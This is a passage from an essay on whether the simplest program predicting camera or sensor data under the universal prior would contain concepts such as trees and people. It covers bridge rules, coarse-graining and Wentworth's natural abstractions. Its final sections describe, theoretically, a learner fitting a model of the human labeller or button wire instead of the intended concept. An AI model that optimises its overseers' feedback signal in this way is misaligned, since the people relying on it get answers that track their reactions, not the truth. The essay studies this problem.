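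Engineers write short routines for tasks like these. If the decoder needs nothing else, a few tens of thousands of bits might be enough, about as many as the laws need. But nobody has written a decoder that starts from quantum fields, where even the voltage on a wire takes some work to define. A much higher guess from online discussions is one to a few megabytes, on the assumption that the bridge contains hundreds of intermediate theories, each about as complicated as Newtonian mechanics. A megabyte is 8 million bits, fifty times Hutter's larger figure for the laws. The lower guess seems closer for a digital camera, since its designers made the output easy to read. The bridge would need the intermediate theories if it had to compute the picture itself, but the physics program already does that.

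### A thousand bits, paid once

Kosoy and Appel discuss the obvious reply to worries about these numbers. By the dominance theorem, a thousand-bit bridge rule adds only about a thousand bits to the universal prior's total log loss, and a camera recording a million bits a second records that many in a millisecond. Even for a bridge rule of 8 million bits, the loss is no more than eight seconds' worth of recording.

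Part of their reply is that practical learners don't have such a strong bound. For Thompson sampling, a standard method of learning by trial and error, they cite a bound on learning time that grows with the square of the initial uncertainty in bits. Guessing a password can take even longer. A six-digit password contains only about 20 bits of information, but an agent that learns from a wrong guess only that it was wrong may need a million attempts. Both examples concern agents that must act to learn. The ideal predictor of a sensor stream only observes, and the dominance bound applies to it in full.

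Suppose somebody throws a towel over the camera. "All the pixels go black" is a short description of this event in the data, although the same event is very complicated to describe in terms of fields. A hypothesis on which ordinary physics holds until the pixels go black, and something else happens afterwards, is therefore only slightly longer than ordinary physics. If the addition takes 30 bits, the altered hypothesis has about a billionth of the weight of the original, and footage without towels can't reduce that share because both hypotheses predict it equally well. Kosoy and Appel find this irrational, because a towel should not cast doubt on the laws of nature. The shortest program still wouldn't include such a human-scale event, since the extra clause adds bits and predicts nothing new until the towel lands, but a program that already has a decoder needs few extra bits to include one.

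Their fuller answer to the retort depends on what the rival predictor contains. The rival is an agent that identifies itself in the universe by its own source code. If it cares only about its own experiences, it can be treated as an ordinary agent with an unusual prior. The dominance theorem doesn't guarantee that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent that uses the universal prior to choose its actions, will do nearly as well. The theorem's constant depends on the length of the rival's program, which here includes the agent's source code. Kosoy and Appel cite a result that an agent's intelligence, as measured by the universal prior, can't exceed its Kolmogorov complexity. A highly intelligent agent therefore has long source code and needs a lot of data to catch up. AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no finite source code.

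Kosoy qualified this in the interview with Filan, saying that an agent with access to a computer might be able to use it to run a short version of its own code, and might then discover the self-locating hypothesis unaided.

The answer is convincing for the rival it considers, but a predictor with a camera has a different rival, the laws plus a bridge rule, whose length does not include an agent's code. The retort is correct against that rival, and a long bridge rule does no lasting harm to the forecasts.

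This doesn't rescue premise 3, because the premise is needed to rank programs, and ranking is far more sensitive to small differences in length than forecasting is. Kosoy pointed out to Filan that a hypothesis whose bridge is a hundred bits shorter gains a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ in weight, about 10³⁰. She was describing Paul Christiano's worry that some other channel for reading bits out of a simulated universe may be simpler than the true one. A hundred-bit difference has no noticeable effect on the forecasts after a fraction of a second, but it can decide which of two equally accurate programs is shorter.

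### The bridge from objects to pixels

Suppose, then, that the bridge from fields to pixels is as expensive as anybody fears. Whether this favours a human-level model depends on what the human-level model needs in its place. A list of trees and neighbours is not a video either. Let W be the length of a world model, B the length of its bridge rule and N its noise term. The human-level model has the smaller total if and only if

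B(physics) − B(human) > [W(human) − W(physics)] + [N(human) − N(physics)].

This is Hutter's inequality for the planets with noise terms added. The length of the physical bridge rule matters only to the extent that it exceeds that of the human-level one.

The bridge from objects to pixels is a drawing program like those used to make animated films. It has to include perspective, the shapes and textures of leaves and faces, shadows, haze, lens distortion and the sensor's response to colour. If the camera compresses its files, the drawing program also needs the compression software, because the sensor stream consists of the compressed bits. In the physics program, all of this follows from the simulation of the light, lens and chip. The object model can therefore need a longer bridge than the physics model, even though its terms are closer to the picture.

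There is also a limit on how far the comparison can go the other way. A physics program could always use the human-level bridge, by first finding the trees and neighbours in the fields and then drawing them. Its own shortest bridge of that quality is therefore no longer than

Length(locators for the objects) + B(human) + a constant.

The excess is at most about the length of the locators. The theory of how trees and people behave is longer than the laws of physics, and any loss of accuracy adds to the length of the human-level description. The human-level model would therefore give the shorter total only if the code for recognising trees and people in the fields were longer than these two additions combined.

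Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose physics needs 160,000 bits for its laws and 8 million for its bridge, while the human-level model needs 2 million bits for its drawing program and 5,000 bits for each of 1,000 kinds of object. The totals are 8.16 million and 7 million, so the human-level model is shorter by 1.16 million bits. If physics then saves one bit in every thousand on a stream of a million bits a second, it makes up the difference in about 19 minutes. If it saves nothing, the human-level model stays shorter. If the bridge needs only 20,000 bits, physics totals 180,000 bits and is shorter from the start.

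The bridge rule therefore gives the human-level model an advantage only if the decoder is long, even though the camera writes out its own bits, and drawing the objects is comparatively easy. The theory of the objects must also be short, and 5,000 bits is about 600 characters of text, which is very little for a theory of neighbours. Even then, the advantage lasts only if physics predicts almost nothing that the human-level model misses. The first two conditions look unlikely for a digital camera, and whether the last one holds depends on the data stream.

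A long bridge rule could also bring a human concept into the physics program itself, if the concept helped to find or follow the sensor. But a general account of trees or people wouldn't help to locate one sensor. The rule might contain concepts more like "wire" and "clock signal". The program would then contain more than fundamental physics, but the argument's conclusion about people would still hold.

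### Doing without bridge rules

Kosoy and Appel want to do without a bridge rule and the length it adds to a hypothesis. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis describes the physical universe as if from outside, along with the outputs of computations and how the two are connected. The agent knows its own source code and searches the described universe for places where that code is running. If the code is running there with a certain input, the hypothesis predicts that input as an experience. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations a universe runs by checking whether the universe would look different if a computation had given a different output. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that may be about to see a red room. The test compares two cases. Given a red room as input, the agent's program outputs "raise the left hand" in one case and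 "raise the right hand" in the other. If the physical universe differs between the two cases, it contains the agent looking at a red room; otherwise, the agent has no grounds to expect one.

"Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the theory handles ignorance. The agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses 7 × 9 to illustrate what it means for a computation to run. As long as nobody multiplies the two numbers and nothing else in the universe depends on the product, physics is compatible with any answer. Once somebody enters the multiplication into a working calculator, physics is compatible only with 63, which means the universe has run the computation.

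The method removes the towel problem, because the camera has no special place in the description of the universe and a law that mentioned it would be very long. But the agent's source code now picks out the observer, and its length isn't counted. In the notation of Kolmogorov complexity, the theory replaces K(x) with something closer to K(x|y), where y is the agent's program. Kosoy and Appel suggest measuring length relative to the source code to make the two kinds of agent more comparable. A camera's file has no such program attached, so the theory doesn't apply to a bare sensor stream without further assumptions.

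In the original version of infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent can be certain that a computation is running but never that one isn't, because a finer description of the universe might always reveal more computations. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it can't usefully prefer that a computation not run, even one that amounts to a person in misery. Kosoy later called this the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction with a more conservative bridge transform, which starts from the possibilities that involve no more running computations than the physics requires. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair but expected it to interfere with learning, because the results might become inconsistent when an agent moves from a coarse description of the world to a finer one. They had also not yet proved bounds on how fast a physicalist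 agent learns.

The theory lets each hypothesis choose its own vocabulary for physical states, so one hypothesis may describe the universe in quantum fields and another in everyday objects. Because the total includes no bridge rule, the second gains nothing from being close to the picture. An agent of this kind scores outcomes by which computations the universe runs, and Kosoy and Appel suggest that human preferences rely on a "theory of people" implicit in the brain. On that view, the concept of a person is part of the agent's preferences, and its model of the world doesn't need one.

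## A thermometer in a gas and when a coarse-grained model is shorter

Whether physics overtakes a human-level model depends on how many bits its better predictions save. That number is hard to estimate for a camera, because it records trees, neighbours and weather at once. A digital thermometer in a sealed box of gas records only temperature. Suppose it sends one reading a second and the predictor receives nothing else.

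Two hypotheses could explain the readings, a coarse-grained model and a molecular model. The coarse-grained model's only variable is the temperature. It has a rule for how the temperature drifts towards the room's, and a probability distribution for the instrument's small random errors. The molecular model has laws of motion for the molecules, a probability distribution over their starting positions and velocities, and a bridge rule that turns their impacts on the thermometer into a number.

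### Averaging over the molecules

Judged only by the information needed to specify a gas's state, the molecular model seems far too long to be the shortest program. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, consider a cubic centimetre of argon with a fixed temperature, pressure and number of atoms. They put the information in its exact microscopic state at 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. The only bulk quantity that can still fluctuate is the internal energy, which takes 33.3 bits to specify.

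But the molecular model doesn't have to specify the microscopic state, because its noise term counts only the information in the readings. Take a toy gas with eight equally likely states, six of which give a reading of 20.1 degrees and two a reading of 20.2. Naming the exact state would take three bits. A reading of 20.1 adds only log₂(8/6), or about 0.42 bits, to the noise term, whichever of the six states the gas is in. The model then discards the other two states, and its next forecast averages over the six that remain.

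The molecular model's length is therefore the combined length of its laws, its bridge rule and a short recipe for the starting distribution. The total is tens of thousands of bits, perhaps more, but far less than 10²⁰.

### The break-even point

Let L be the length of a model, including its bridge rule, and let b be the average number of bits that each reading adds to its noise term. After n readings the total is L + nb. The two totals are equal when

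L(macro) + n·b(macro) = L(micro) + n·b(micro),

where "macro" stands for the temperature model and "micro" for the molecular one. Solving for n gives

n = [L(micro) − L(macro)] / [b(macro) − b(micro)].

In words, the number of readings needed is the extra length of the molecular model divided by the bits it saves per reading.

Nobody has written either program, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose the temperature model is 2,000 bits long and leaves 0.500 bits of noise per reading, while the molecular model and its bridge take 25,000 bits and leave 0.499. The molecular program is 23,000 bits longer but saves a thousandth of a bit per reading, so the totals are equal after 23 million readings, at about 11.5 million bits each. At one reading a second, that takes about 266 days.

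The switch itself is quick. If the savings arrive evenly, the odds go from 1,024 to 1 for temperature to 1,024 to 1 for molecules in 20,000 readings, or about five and a half hours. The date of the switch is much less certain, because it depends on two numbers that nobody knows:

| Extra length of the molecular model (bits) | Saving per reading (bits) | Readings to break even | Time at one a second |
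|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | 0.001 | 23 million | 266 days |
| 23,000 | 0.00001 | 2.3 billion | 73 years |
| 178,000 | 0.001 | 178 million | 5.6 years |
| 8,158,000 | 0.001 | 8.2 billion | about 260 years |
| 23,000 | 0 | no number is enough | never |

The third and fourth rows use Hutter's larger figure for the laws, with a bridge of 20,000 bits in the third row and 8 million bits in the fourth.

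However accurate the molecular model is, it can't save more bits than the temperature model uses to encode noise. At half a bit per reading, the temperature model takes 46,000 readings, or about 13 hours, to use 23,000 bits on noise. Until then, even a perfect forecaster of the molecular model's length would give a longer total description than the temperature model.

For 266 days, then, the universal prior's forecasts follow the temperature model, even though the molecular model predicts slightly better on average. This delay resembles the catch-up phenomenon, which *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) uses to explain why Bayesian averaging sometimes learns slowly. The paper's remedy is a modified average called the switch distribution. Switching wouldn't help here. A program that used the temperature model first and the molecular model later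 would contain both, so it would always be longer than the molecular model alone and predict no better.

### When temperature is enough

The last row of the table is the strongest form of the coarse-graining reply. Write m for the temperature and s for the complete microscopic state. The temperature screens off the microscopic detail if

P(next reading | m, s) = P(next reading | m).

Knowing the position of every molecule would then not improve the forecast. The temperature model stays 23,000 bits shorter however long the stream gets, so the universal prior gives it 2^23,000 times as much weight.

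Premise 4 rests on the reverse of this equation, in which a fact such as "there is a tree" adds nothing to a forecast based on the complete state. The two equations can both hold, because the complete state determines the temperature, and the temperature is all that a forecast for this sensor needs from the state. So a concept's redundancy given the microscopic state isn't enough for premise 4 to exclude it from the shortest program. If each description is redundant given the other, only their lengths matter, and here the one that uses temperature is shorter.

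The temperature model can be shorter even when the equation fails. Knowing the exact state might improve the forecast, but the predictor can only infer that state from past readings. If both models make the same forecast from those readings, the molecular model doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to encode the data.

Shalizi and Moore build a theory of macrostates on this weaker condition. They group all possible sequences of past observations, putting two in the same group if and only if they give the same probabilities for the future. Each group is a "causal state". No predictor with the same observations can do better than a predictor that uses the current causal state, and none that does as well can store less information about the past. For an ideal gas near equilibrium, earlier values of pressure, volume and temperature don't improve predictions made from the current ones.

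Other systems need extra variables. A magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on its past exposure to fields, but a model that includes the current magnetisation can omit that history. Shalizi and Moore recommend adding variables to a coarse description until knowing the past no longer improves predictions made from the present state, and they show that there is a unique coarsest description with that property.

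The 266-day example favors the molecular model because it doesn't allow for refining the temperature model. Suppose the saving of 0.001 bits per reading comes from slow currents that carry warm patches of gas past the thermometer. A third model could add a variable for the currents, using 1,000 more bits, and capture the whole saving. This model would overtake the original temperature model after a million readings, or about 12 days, and the molecular model would never overtake the third model. A physical model has to beat the best coarse-grained model, which may have several variables.

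Shalizi and Moore think temperature is only partly a human convenience. People choose what to measure, but the dynamics then determine which variables predict those measurements. The shortest program may therefore have a reason to use temperature that doesn't depend on human convenience. They also point out that entropy can't be only a measure of ignorance, because an ice cube's melting doesn't depend on what anyone knows about it.

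They also calculate how much of the information in each description of the argon affects its future. Over a millisecond, 28.9 of the 33.3 bits in the internal energy (87%) affect it. For the microscopic state, the figure is 50% over just a nanosecond and would be practically zero over a millisecond. This explains why thermodynamics is so efficient to work with, but it doesn't settle which program is shorter, because the figures count information in the state, most of which neither program has to include.

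Some materials are harder to describe with a coarse-grained model than a gas is. Ordinary glass is brittle under a sudden blow but flows like a liquid under stresses that last long enough, and its magnetic equivalents, called spin glasses, respond on time scales that differ by a factor of 10¹⁶. Shalizi and Moore can still find macrostates for a spin glass, but the variables are the probabilities of a huge number of temporary arrangements. So a coarse-grained model exists in principle, but generating those variables from the microscopic rule would probably be easier than listing them.

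### Randomness that no model predicts

Even a complete list of the states of a gas's molecules would soon be of little use. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, treat molecules as billiard balls and calculate how soon quantum uncertainty makes it impossible to say which ball hits which. A nitrogen molecule in air travels for about a nanosecond between collisions. By then, the quantum uncertainty in its sideways position is about 18 times its radius, so its next collision is uncertain. For real billiard balls, the uncertainty starts far smaller than an atom, but each collision multiplies it by about 70, so it reaches the size of a ball after eight collisions.

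Between two thermometer readings, each molecule collides about a billion times. Little persists from one reading to the next except bulk quantities such as energy and flow, which a coarse-grained model can include. The molecular model's true saving on a gas is therefore plausibly close to zero, although the estimate treats molecules as idealised balls.

Quantum randomness also makes up a large part of the total for any hypothesis about a camera, although it doesn't affect the ranking. Hutter speaks of "huge additive constants". Suppose 300,000 of the million bits a camera records each second are random sensor noise. In a day they add about 26 billion bits to the noise term, more than 3,000 times the length of an 8-million-bit bridge rule.

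These bits cancel exactly only if both models give the random events the right probabilities. A model that gives heads a probability of 60% when the coin is fair has a noise term of about 1.03 bits per toss instead of 1. The extra 0.03 bits lengthen that model's description of the data, while the other bit is common to all models and cancels.

Albrecht and Phillips argue that the outcome of a coin toss is a quantum event. The timing of the nerve signals that trigger the flip is uncertain by about a millisecond, probably because water molecules randomly jostle channels in the nerve cells. At typical hand and coin speeds, a millisecond changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, which is enough to decide between heads and tails. They offer this as a plausibility argument and admit leaving out significant factors. If they are right, a physics program that has seen the whole film up to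 the toss must still assign 50% to heads, as common sense does.

All this would change if Schmidhuber were right that a small program generates the apparent randomness. Only a model that followed individual quantum events could use such a program. That model would save billions of bits a day on the camera's stream, and would give a shorter description than any coarse-grained model could.

### Coarse-graining in cellular automata

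One has to estimate whether microscopic detail matters in a gas, but one can check it in a cellular automaton. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld checked this for the 256 "elementary" automata, which consist of a single row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, so eight bits specify a rule, and the rules are numbered from 0 to 255.

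In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld divide the row into blocks of N cells and replace each block with one coarse cell. They then look for a rule that updates the coarse cells using only the coarse cells. For every starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then coarse-graining must give exactly the same result as coarse-graining first and then running the new rule for one step.

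Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. If we group its cells in threes and call a coarse cell black only when all three are black, the coarse cells follow rule 128, under which black regions shrink from the edges. Changing a single fine cell can alter a growing area of the fine pattern, but if the starting coarse cells stay the same, so does the whole coarse pattern. Similarly, the molecules in a gas move chaotically while its temperature stays steady.

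Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. In a longer account, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they argue that nearly every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale. Their evidence is numerical, and they say they can't prove the claim.

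Their exhaustive search for coarse versions with two colours had to stop at blocks of four cells, because the number of possible groupings grows as 2 to the power 2ᴺ for blocks of N cells. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) extended the search to blocks of seven on an ordinary laptop by dropping a partial grouping as soon as it led to a contradiction. They found 56 new pairs of rules, all with blocks of five or six. Twenty rules still had no two-colour coarse version, including the original 16, which they listed as an open problem.

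Coarse-graining works in many cellular automata as well as in our physics, contrary to a claim in online discussions that automata have too few conservation laws for quantities like temperature and pressure to be useful. It succeeded for 240 of 256 automata on a test that requires the coarse-grained description to hold for every possible arrangement. Temperature would fail that test, because thermodynamics holds only with overwhelming probability.

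But the count makes coarse-graining look more useful than it is. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, yet one of its coarse versions is rule 0, which turns every cell white at the next step. In that version, a coarse cell is black only if its block reads 01010, and the version works only because rule 110 never produces that pattern. Another version of rule 110 uses blocks of six cells and merges just two of the 64 possible blocks. Many of Song and Grochow's new pairs also lead to rule 0 or to rule 255, which turns every cell black. For rule 30, *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) remarks that the approach doesn't seem to reveal very much.

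The part of the claim about conservation laws has some support. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which black cells are cars that move right when the road ahead is clear, so the number of cars never changes. Its coarse version has three colours, for empty road, flowing traffic and a jam, which represent density much like the density of a gas. Scientists also build lattice gases, automata that conserve particles and momentum so that fluid-like behaviour appears at large scales. Automata that conserve such quantities can therefore have something like thermodynamics, although an automaton picked at random may not.

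These automata are simple enough that we can also compare program lengths. Suppose a sensor records only the coarse cells of rule 146, and the starting row is random. A program that uses rule 128 needs eight bits for the rule. A program that uses rule 146 needs eight bits for the rule, another eight for a table of which blocks count as black, and a loop that runs three steps at a time. Both have the same noise term, about 0.54 bits for each coarse cell in the first row and nothing after that. The rule 128 program is therefore shorter however much data the sensor records, but only by about a dozen bits.

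Other coarse-grained versions take longer to write down than the microscopic rule. Rule 146 also has a version with 62 colours, in which each cell summarises a block of six. Its rule table has 62³, or 238,328, entries, and writing them out would take about 1.4 million bits. A program that states rule 146, runs it for six steps on every combination of blocks and merges the results is far shorter. The shortest program for this coarse-grained model would therefore contain the microscopic rule. The same could happen with materials whose bulk properties fill long tables that quantum mechanics could generate.

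### Many domains and one set of laws

A thermometer is a favorable case for the coarse-graining reply because one variable is enough to model its readings. For a camera that films many kinds of things, a coarse-grained model needs many theories, while the physics program uses the same laws for all of them.

Hutter directs his argument for unified theories against pluralists, who hold that science needs different theories at different scales and can do without a fundamental one. As an invented example, suppose there are fifty coarse-grained theories of 2,000 bits each, and 600 of those bits are arithmetic and other mathematics that all the theories use. Separately, the theories take 100,000 bits. Joined into one program, they take 70,600, because the shared mathematics appears only once.

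The joined program still has to handle situations where two theories apply. A hot glass that falls into cold water involves heat, motion and fracture, and separate theories of each won't predict the cracks. Fifty theories form 1,225 pairs. If one pair in ten needs a special rule of 300 bits, the rules add about 37,000 bits. Hutter dismisses dividing up the overlap arbitrarily and averaging the conflicting forecasts as naive or ugly solutions, and inaccurate forecasts would also lengthen the noise term.

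The number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of theories, so the coarse-grained total accelerates while the physics total stays where it is. With 160,000 bits for the laws and 20,000 for the bridge rule, the comparison runs:

| Coarse-grained theories needed | Their total length (bits) | Laws and bridge rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16,000 | 180,000 |
| 50 | 107,000 | 180,000 |
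| 73 | 182,000 | 180,000 |
| 100 | 289,000 | 180,000 |

Physics becomes shorter at the 73rd theory, even if it predicts no better than the others. If the bridge took 8 million bits, this would happen at about the 693rd. (The coarse-grained total leaves out the drawing program that turns objects into pixels, which would bring both numbers down.)

The table understates the length of the physics program because it leaves out historical accidents. Coarse-grained theories contain some of these, such as the depth of a harbour or the leaf shape of a tree species. The laws don't determine them, so the physics program also needs bits for them, in its noise term, as the footage reveals them. If 400 bits of each theory record accidents, physics saves only 1,000 bits per theory plus the special rules, and the crossing moves from the 73rd theory to the 82nd.

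Coarse-grained theories can also unify different phenomena. Heat spreading through a spoon and ink spreading through water obey the same equation, and large parts of mechanics and optics are general without mentioning atoms. The strongest competitor to fundamental physics may therefore be a handful of broad theories with long tables of material properties. Fundamental laws shorten the description most by replacing those tables, because the density of copper, the colour of rust and the boiling point of water all follow from the behaviour of electrons and nuclei.

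### From a door sensor to a laboratory camera

The length of a stream matters less than how much noise a good coarse-grained model leaves in it. Suppose a sensor on a neighbour's front door records once a minute whether the door is open. A few rules about working hours, weekends and holidays might leave 0.01 bits of noise per reading, or about 5,300 bits a year. A physics program that is 178,000 bits longer would need 34 years of readings to make up for its extra length, even if it predicted every opening perfectly. It can't do that, because the readings reveal almost nothing about the neighbour's brain. The shortest program for this stream very probably describes the neighbour's habits.

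A camera aimed at the same door also records rain, shadows, insects and reflections in the glass. At a million bits a second, a saving of one bit in a million would make up for 8 million bits of extra length in about three months. Physics may not save even that much, since ordinary optics and mechanics already predict most of what is predictable in such footage. If it saves nothing, the case for physics depends on the shared laws, and that case gets stronger as the camera films more kinds of things. It is stronger still if the camera is in a laboratory, where the displays of spectrometers and particle detectors show effects that everyday theories don't predict at all.

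However, the shared laws need not be the most fundamental ones. Hutter describes quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, as covering all physical and chemical processes except radioactivity and gravity. A program for an ordinary street scene might use that theory, a simple law of gravity and a list of the masses and charges of atomic nuclei. It would include quarks only if they shortened the list by more than the length of the laws needed to describe them, or if the camera filmed an experiment that depended on them. Such a program would be coarse-grained, since it would treat each nucleus as a single object, but its parts, like quarks, would not correspond to people.

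## A simulated forest and simulated people

Suppose the shortest program for a woodland video is a physics program, perhaps with atomic nuclei in place of quarks. It still generates every tree and walker that the camera films, although the argument concludes that it contains them only implicitly. John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) illustrates this with a forest, as part of his answer to whether AI systems trained to predict things will learn human values.

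A molecule-by-molecule model of the forest contains everything there is to know about trees, just as the physical forest does. When the model runs, branches grow and leaves fall. But its variables are the positions and velocities of molecules, and nothing in it marks which molecules belong to a tree and which to the moss or the air. Counting the trees would require adding a rule for finding them. Wentworth calls this missing piece the "embedding" of trees in the model. Making the model more accurate wouldn't provide the embedding, because the model already predicts everything that trees do.

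The same is true of people. A model of every molecule in a crowd would predict who apologises to whom, so it contains the people's values in the sense needed for prediction, but it has no variable for an apology, a person or anything a person wants.

### Present, represented or extractable

A concept is present in a program if the program's states determine it. It is represented if some separate part of the program, or of its memory as it runs, corresponds to it. It is extractable if a short procedure can find its instances. It is implicit if it is present but not represented, and an implicit concept may or may not be extractable.

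A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on outputs every prime number, though no part of it has anything to do with primes. A short loop that tries divisors will find them all, so primes are implicit in the counting program and easy to extract. Trees aren't present in a program that prints the digits of π. Any map of the forest "found" in those digits would need an address about as long as the map, as it would in the string of all binary numbers.

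The measure of extractability is K(locator | physics program), the length of the shortest program that does the locator's job when it receives the physics program as input. (If the laws are random, the input also includes a record of how the random events turned out.) This input helps because the locator can reuse its arithmetic and can run the simulation as an experiment, for example to see whether a suspected tree bends in the wind. But the help is limited, since a locator could always carry its own copy of the physics program. So, roughly,

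K(locator | physics program) ≥ K(locator) − K(physics program),

and the saving is at most about 160,000 bits on Hutter's larger figure for the laws, plus whatever the initial conditions take.

Representation is the case where the locator is short enough to be little more than an address. Wentworth points out that in some neural networks a single neuron responds to trees. Picking one neuron out of a million takes 20 bits.

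| Concept and model | Present? | Represented? | Length of the locator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes in a program that counts | Yes | No | Short |
| Trees in a molecular model of a forest | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Trees in a network with a "tree" neuron | Yes, approximately | Yes | About 20 bits |
| Trees in a program that prints π | No | No | About as long as a map of the trees |

### From molecules to a flower

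Nobody has written a locator for trees that starts from molecules. *Pointing to a Flower*, another essay by Wentworth, shows how hard it is to write one even for a single flower whose position at one moment is already known. One candidate rule starts from the DNA in the region the flower occupies at that moment. The rule defines the flower as everything inside any cell membrane that encloses nearly the same DNA, plus anything within a few microns of such a membrane.

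This rule can follow the flower as it grows and sways, but it has counterexamples. Expansion microscopy, a laboratory technique that swells a specimen, can burst the cells and destroy the membranes, yet the flower is still the same flower. Cloned plants share their DNA, so the rule would treat them as one plant. The rule also doesn't work for anything that was never alive. Another candidate rule fails when someone submerges the flower in water.

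Each repair makes the locator longer. As an invented example, suppose the basic rule takes 5,000 bits, including the code that recognises membranes and DNA, and each of fifty exceptions takes another 300. The exceptions then take 15,000 bits, three times as many as the basic rule, and the total of 20,000 bits is more than Hutter's lower figure for the laws of physics. A second locator would add fewer bits, because the code that recognises DNA works for mushrooms and people too.

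A rule that identifies people by their DNA would count identical twins as one person and a corpse as a person. Finding what people want is even harder. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth explains that people mostly care about things they infer and never sense directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. These are latent variables, quantities in a person's model of the world that the raw data don't fully determine. To find what somebody wants, one has to find such a variable in the person's brain and then find what it corresponds to in the world.

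For some variables, the second step has an answer that nobody will ever know. Wentworth's example is a person who went missing ten years ago and may be living happily somewhere. A complete physical history includes that person's life, so a locator for happiness could give the answer. The second step has no answer for the happiness of ghosts, because the simulated world contains no ghosts. A locator can find only the thought of a ghost in the brain of somebody who cares about them.

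### Picking out a locator with labels

People may be recoverable in practice from a physics program even if their locator is long. Somebody who can recognise trees, for instance, can label examples and let a search find a locator that fits, rather than write one down themselves.

Suppose the locator is only 10 bits long, and each of the 1,024 possible strings is a working program that sorts regions of the simulated forest into "tree" and "not tree". The labeller picks a region that half the candidates classify as a tree, so the true label eliminates half of them and leaves 512. Labelling another region that splits the remaining candidates evenly leaves 256, and after ten such labels one candidate is left (as long as no two candidates sort every region the same way). For a locator of m bits, the same procedure takes about m labels, so 20,000 labels would be enough for the 20,000-bit locator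 above. Fewer can't be enough in general, because k yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 2ᵏ candidates.

The labels have to be well chosen. If 99% of the remaining candidates agree on the right answer, a label eliminates only 1% of them and supplies about 0.0145 bits. At that rate, identifying the 20,000-bit locator takes about 1.4 million labels. In the worst case, each candidate marks a different single region as a tree, so a label may eliminate only one candidate, just as a wrong password guess rules out only one password.

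Wrong guesses are limited however badly somebody chooses the labels. Let a predictor weight each candidate by 2^(−length) and guess the label that has more weight behind it. Whenever it guesses wrong, at least half of the remaining weight disappears. The true locator's weight of 2^(−m) never disappears, so the predictor can make at most about m mistakes. Over a billion labels, that is at most 20,000 errors for the 20,000-bit locator. (No real computer could search through so many candidates, of course. This is a result about information, like the dominance theorem.)

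### Labels that fit the wrong locator

All this assumes that the labels are correct. In practice, a person looks at pictures and presses a button to label them. The resulting labels are consistent with at least two locators, one that finds trees and one that finds whatever makes this person press the button. The two give different results for a plastic tree that fools the labeller and for a real tree hidden in fog.

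*The Pointers Problem* describes an AI system that shows people pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low when its pictures include a news report of mass graves, but they don't notice killings that nobody reported. Their rankings therefore fit a preference for worlds without genocide less well than a preference for worlds where genocide stays out of the news.

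With a physics program, the unintended locator may well be shorter than the tree locator. A simulation of the world that contains the forest also contains the labeller and the wire from the button. The wire's coordinates take about 350 bits, and the decoder that reads the camera's cable may need only small changes to read this wire. If the unintended locator takes 1,000 bits in total, it is 19,000 bits shorter than the tree locator. It also predicts the labeller's mistakes, which the tree locator has to record as noise, so more labels would increase its lead. The limit on wrong guesses would still hold, but the predictor would be forecasting button presses instead of finding trees.

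Wentworth's essay on alignment describes a more hopeful case. Suppose the learner already has a simple representation of the intended concept, such as a single neuron. It can score well on the labels by using that representation if the data are good enough to indicate the concept but not good enough for the learner to work out how people collected them. Wentworth warns that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

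Suppose the tree locator takes 20 bits, a model of the labeller takes 40,020, and 1% of the labels are wrong. The tree locator then needs about 0.08 extra bits per label to account for the errors. If the model of the labeller predicts every mistake, it makes up for its extra 40,000 bits after about 495,000 labels. The tree locator is therefore favoured from a few dozen well-chosen labels up to about half a million. There is no such range in the physics program, where the tree locator takes 20,000 bits and the wire reader takes 1,000.

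### Natural abstractions

Much therefore depends on whether a model already has trees and people as parts. Wentworth expects this of many models because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information about a thing that is relevant far away. The exact positions of the molecules in a trunk make no usable difference to an observer across the field, because the jostling of air molecules in between wipes out the signal, but the tree's height and species still matter. Similarly, the concept of a human summarises what is relevant about one human to other humans far away.

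A predictor with limited capacity has to throw most of the detail away. If it needs to forecast distant events, it does best to keep the part that affects them, so different predictors should end up with similar summaries. Wentworth states the condition explicitly. A low-level physics model doesn't need abstractions, because it passes all the microscopic information around, and real systems have nowhere near the capacity to do so. The universal prior puts no limit on memory or running time, so this reason for expecting people as parts doesn't apply to it. (A coarse-grained model may still win by being shorter, as it does for the thermometer, but that is a separate reason.)

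In 2020 Wentworth estimated a chance of about 70% that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values. If they did, he gave a 10–20% chance that further training on human feedback would make a system use that embedding as its goal. He put the chance of the whole path working at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He was unsure how to think about values, since they are properties of people rather than objects like trees, and he acknowledged that natural abstraction might be the wrong framework.

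Even if the physics program doesn't use natural abstractions, they could make its locators shorter. Suppose a general procedure can search any simulated world for summaries that stay relevant far away, and list them in order. A locator for trees would then consist of the procedure and the trees' place in the list. If the procedure takes 10,000 bits and the list has a million entries, each concept adds only 20 bits. A thousand concepts would take 30,000 bits in all, compared with up to 20 million for a thousand separate locators of 20,000 bits. Finding the concepts would also take far fewer labels.

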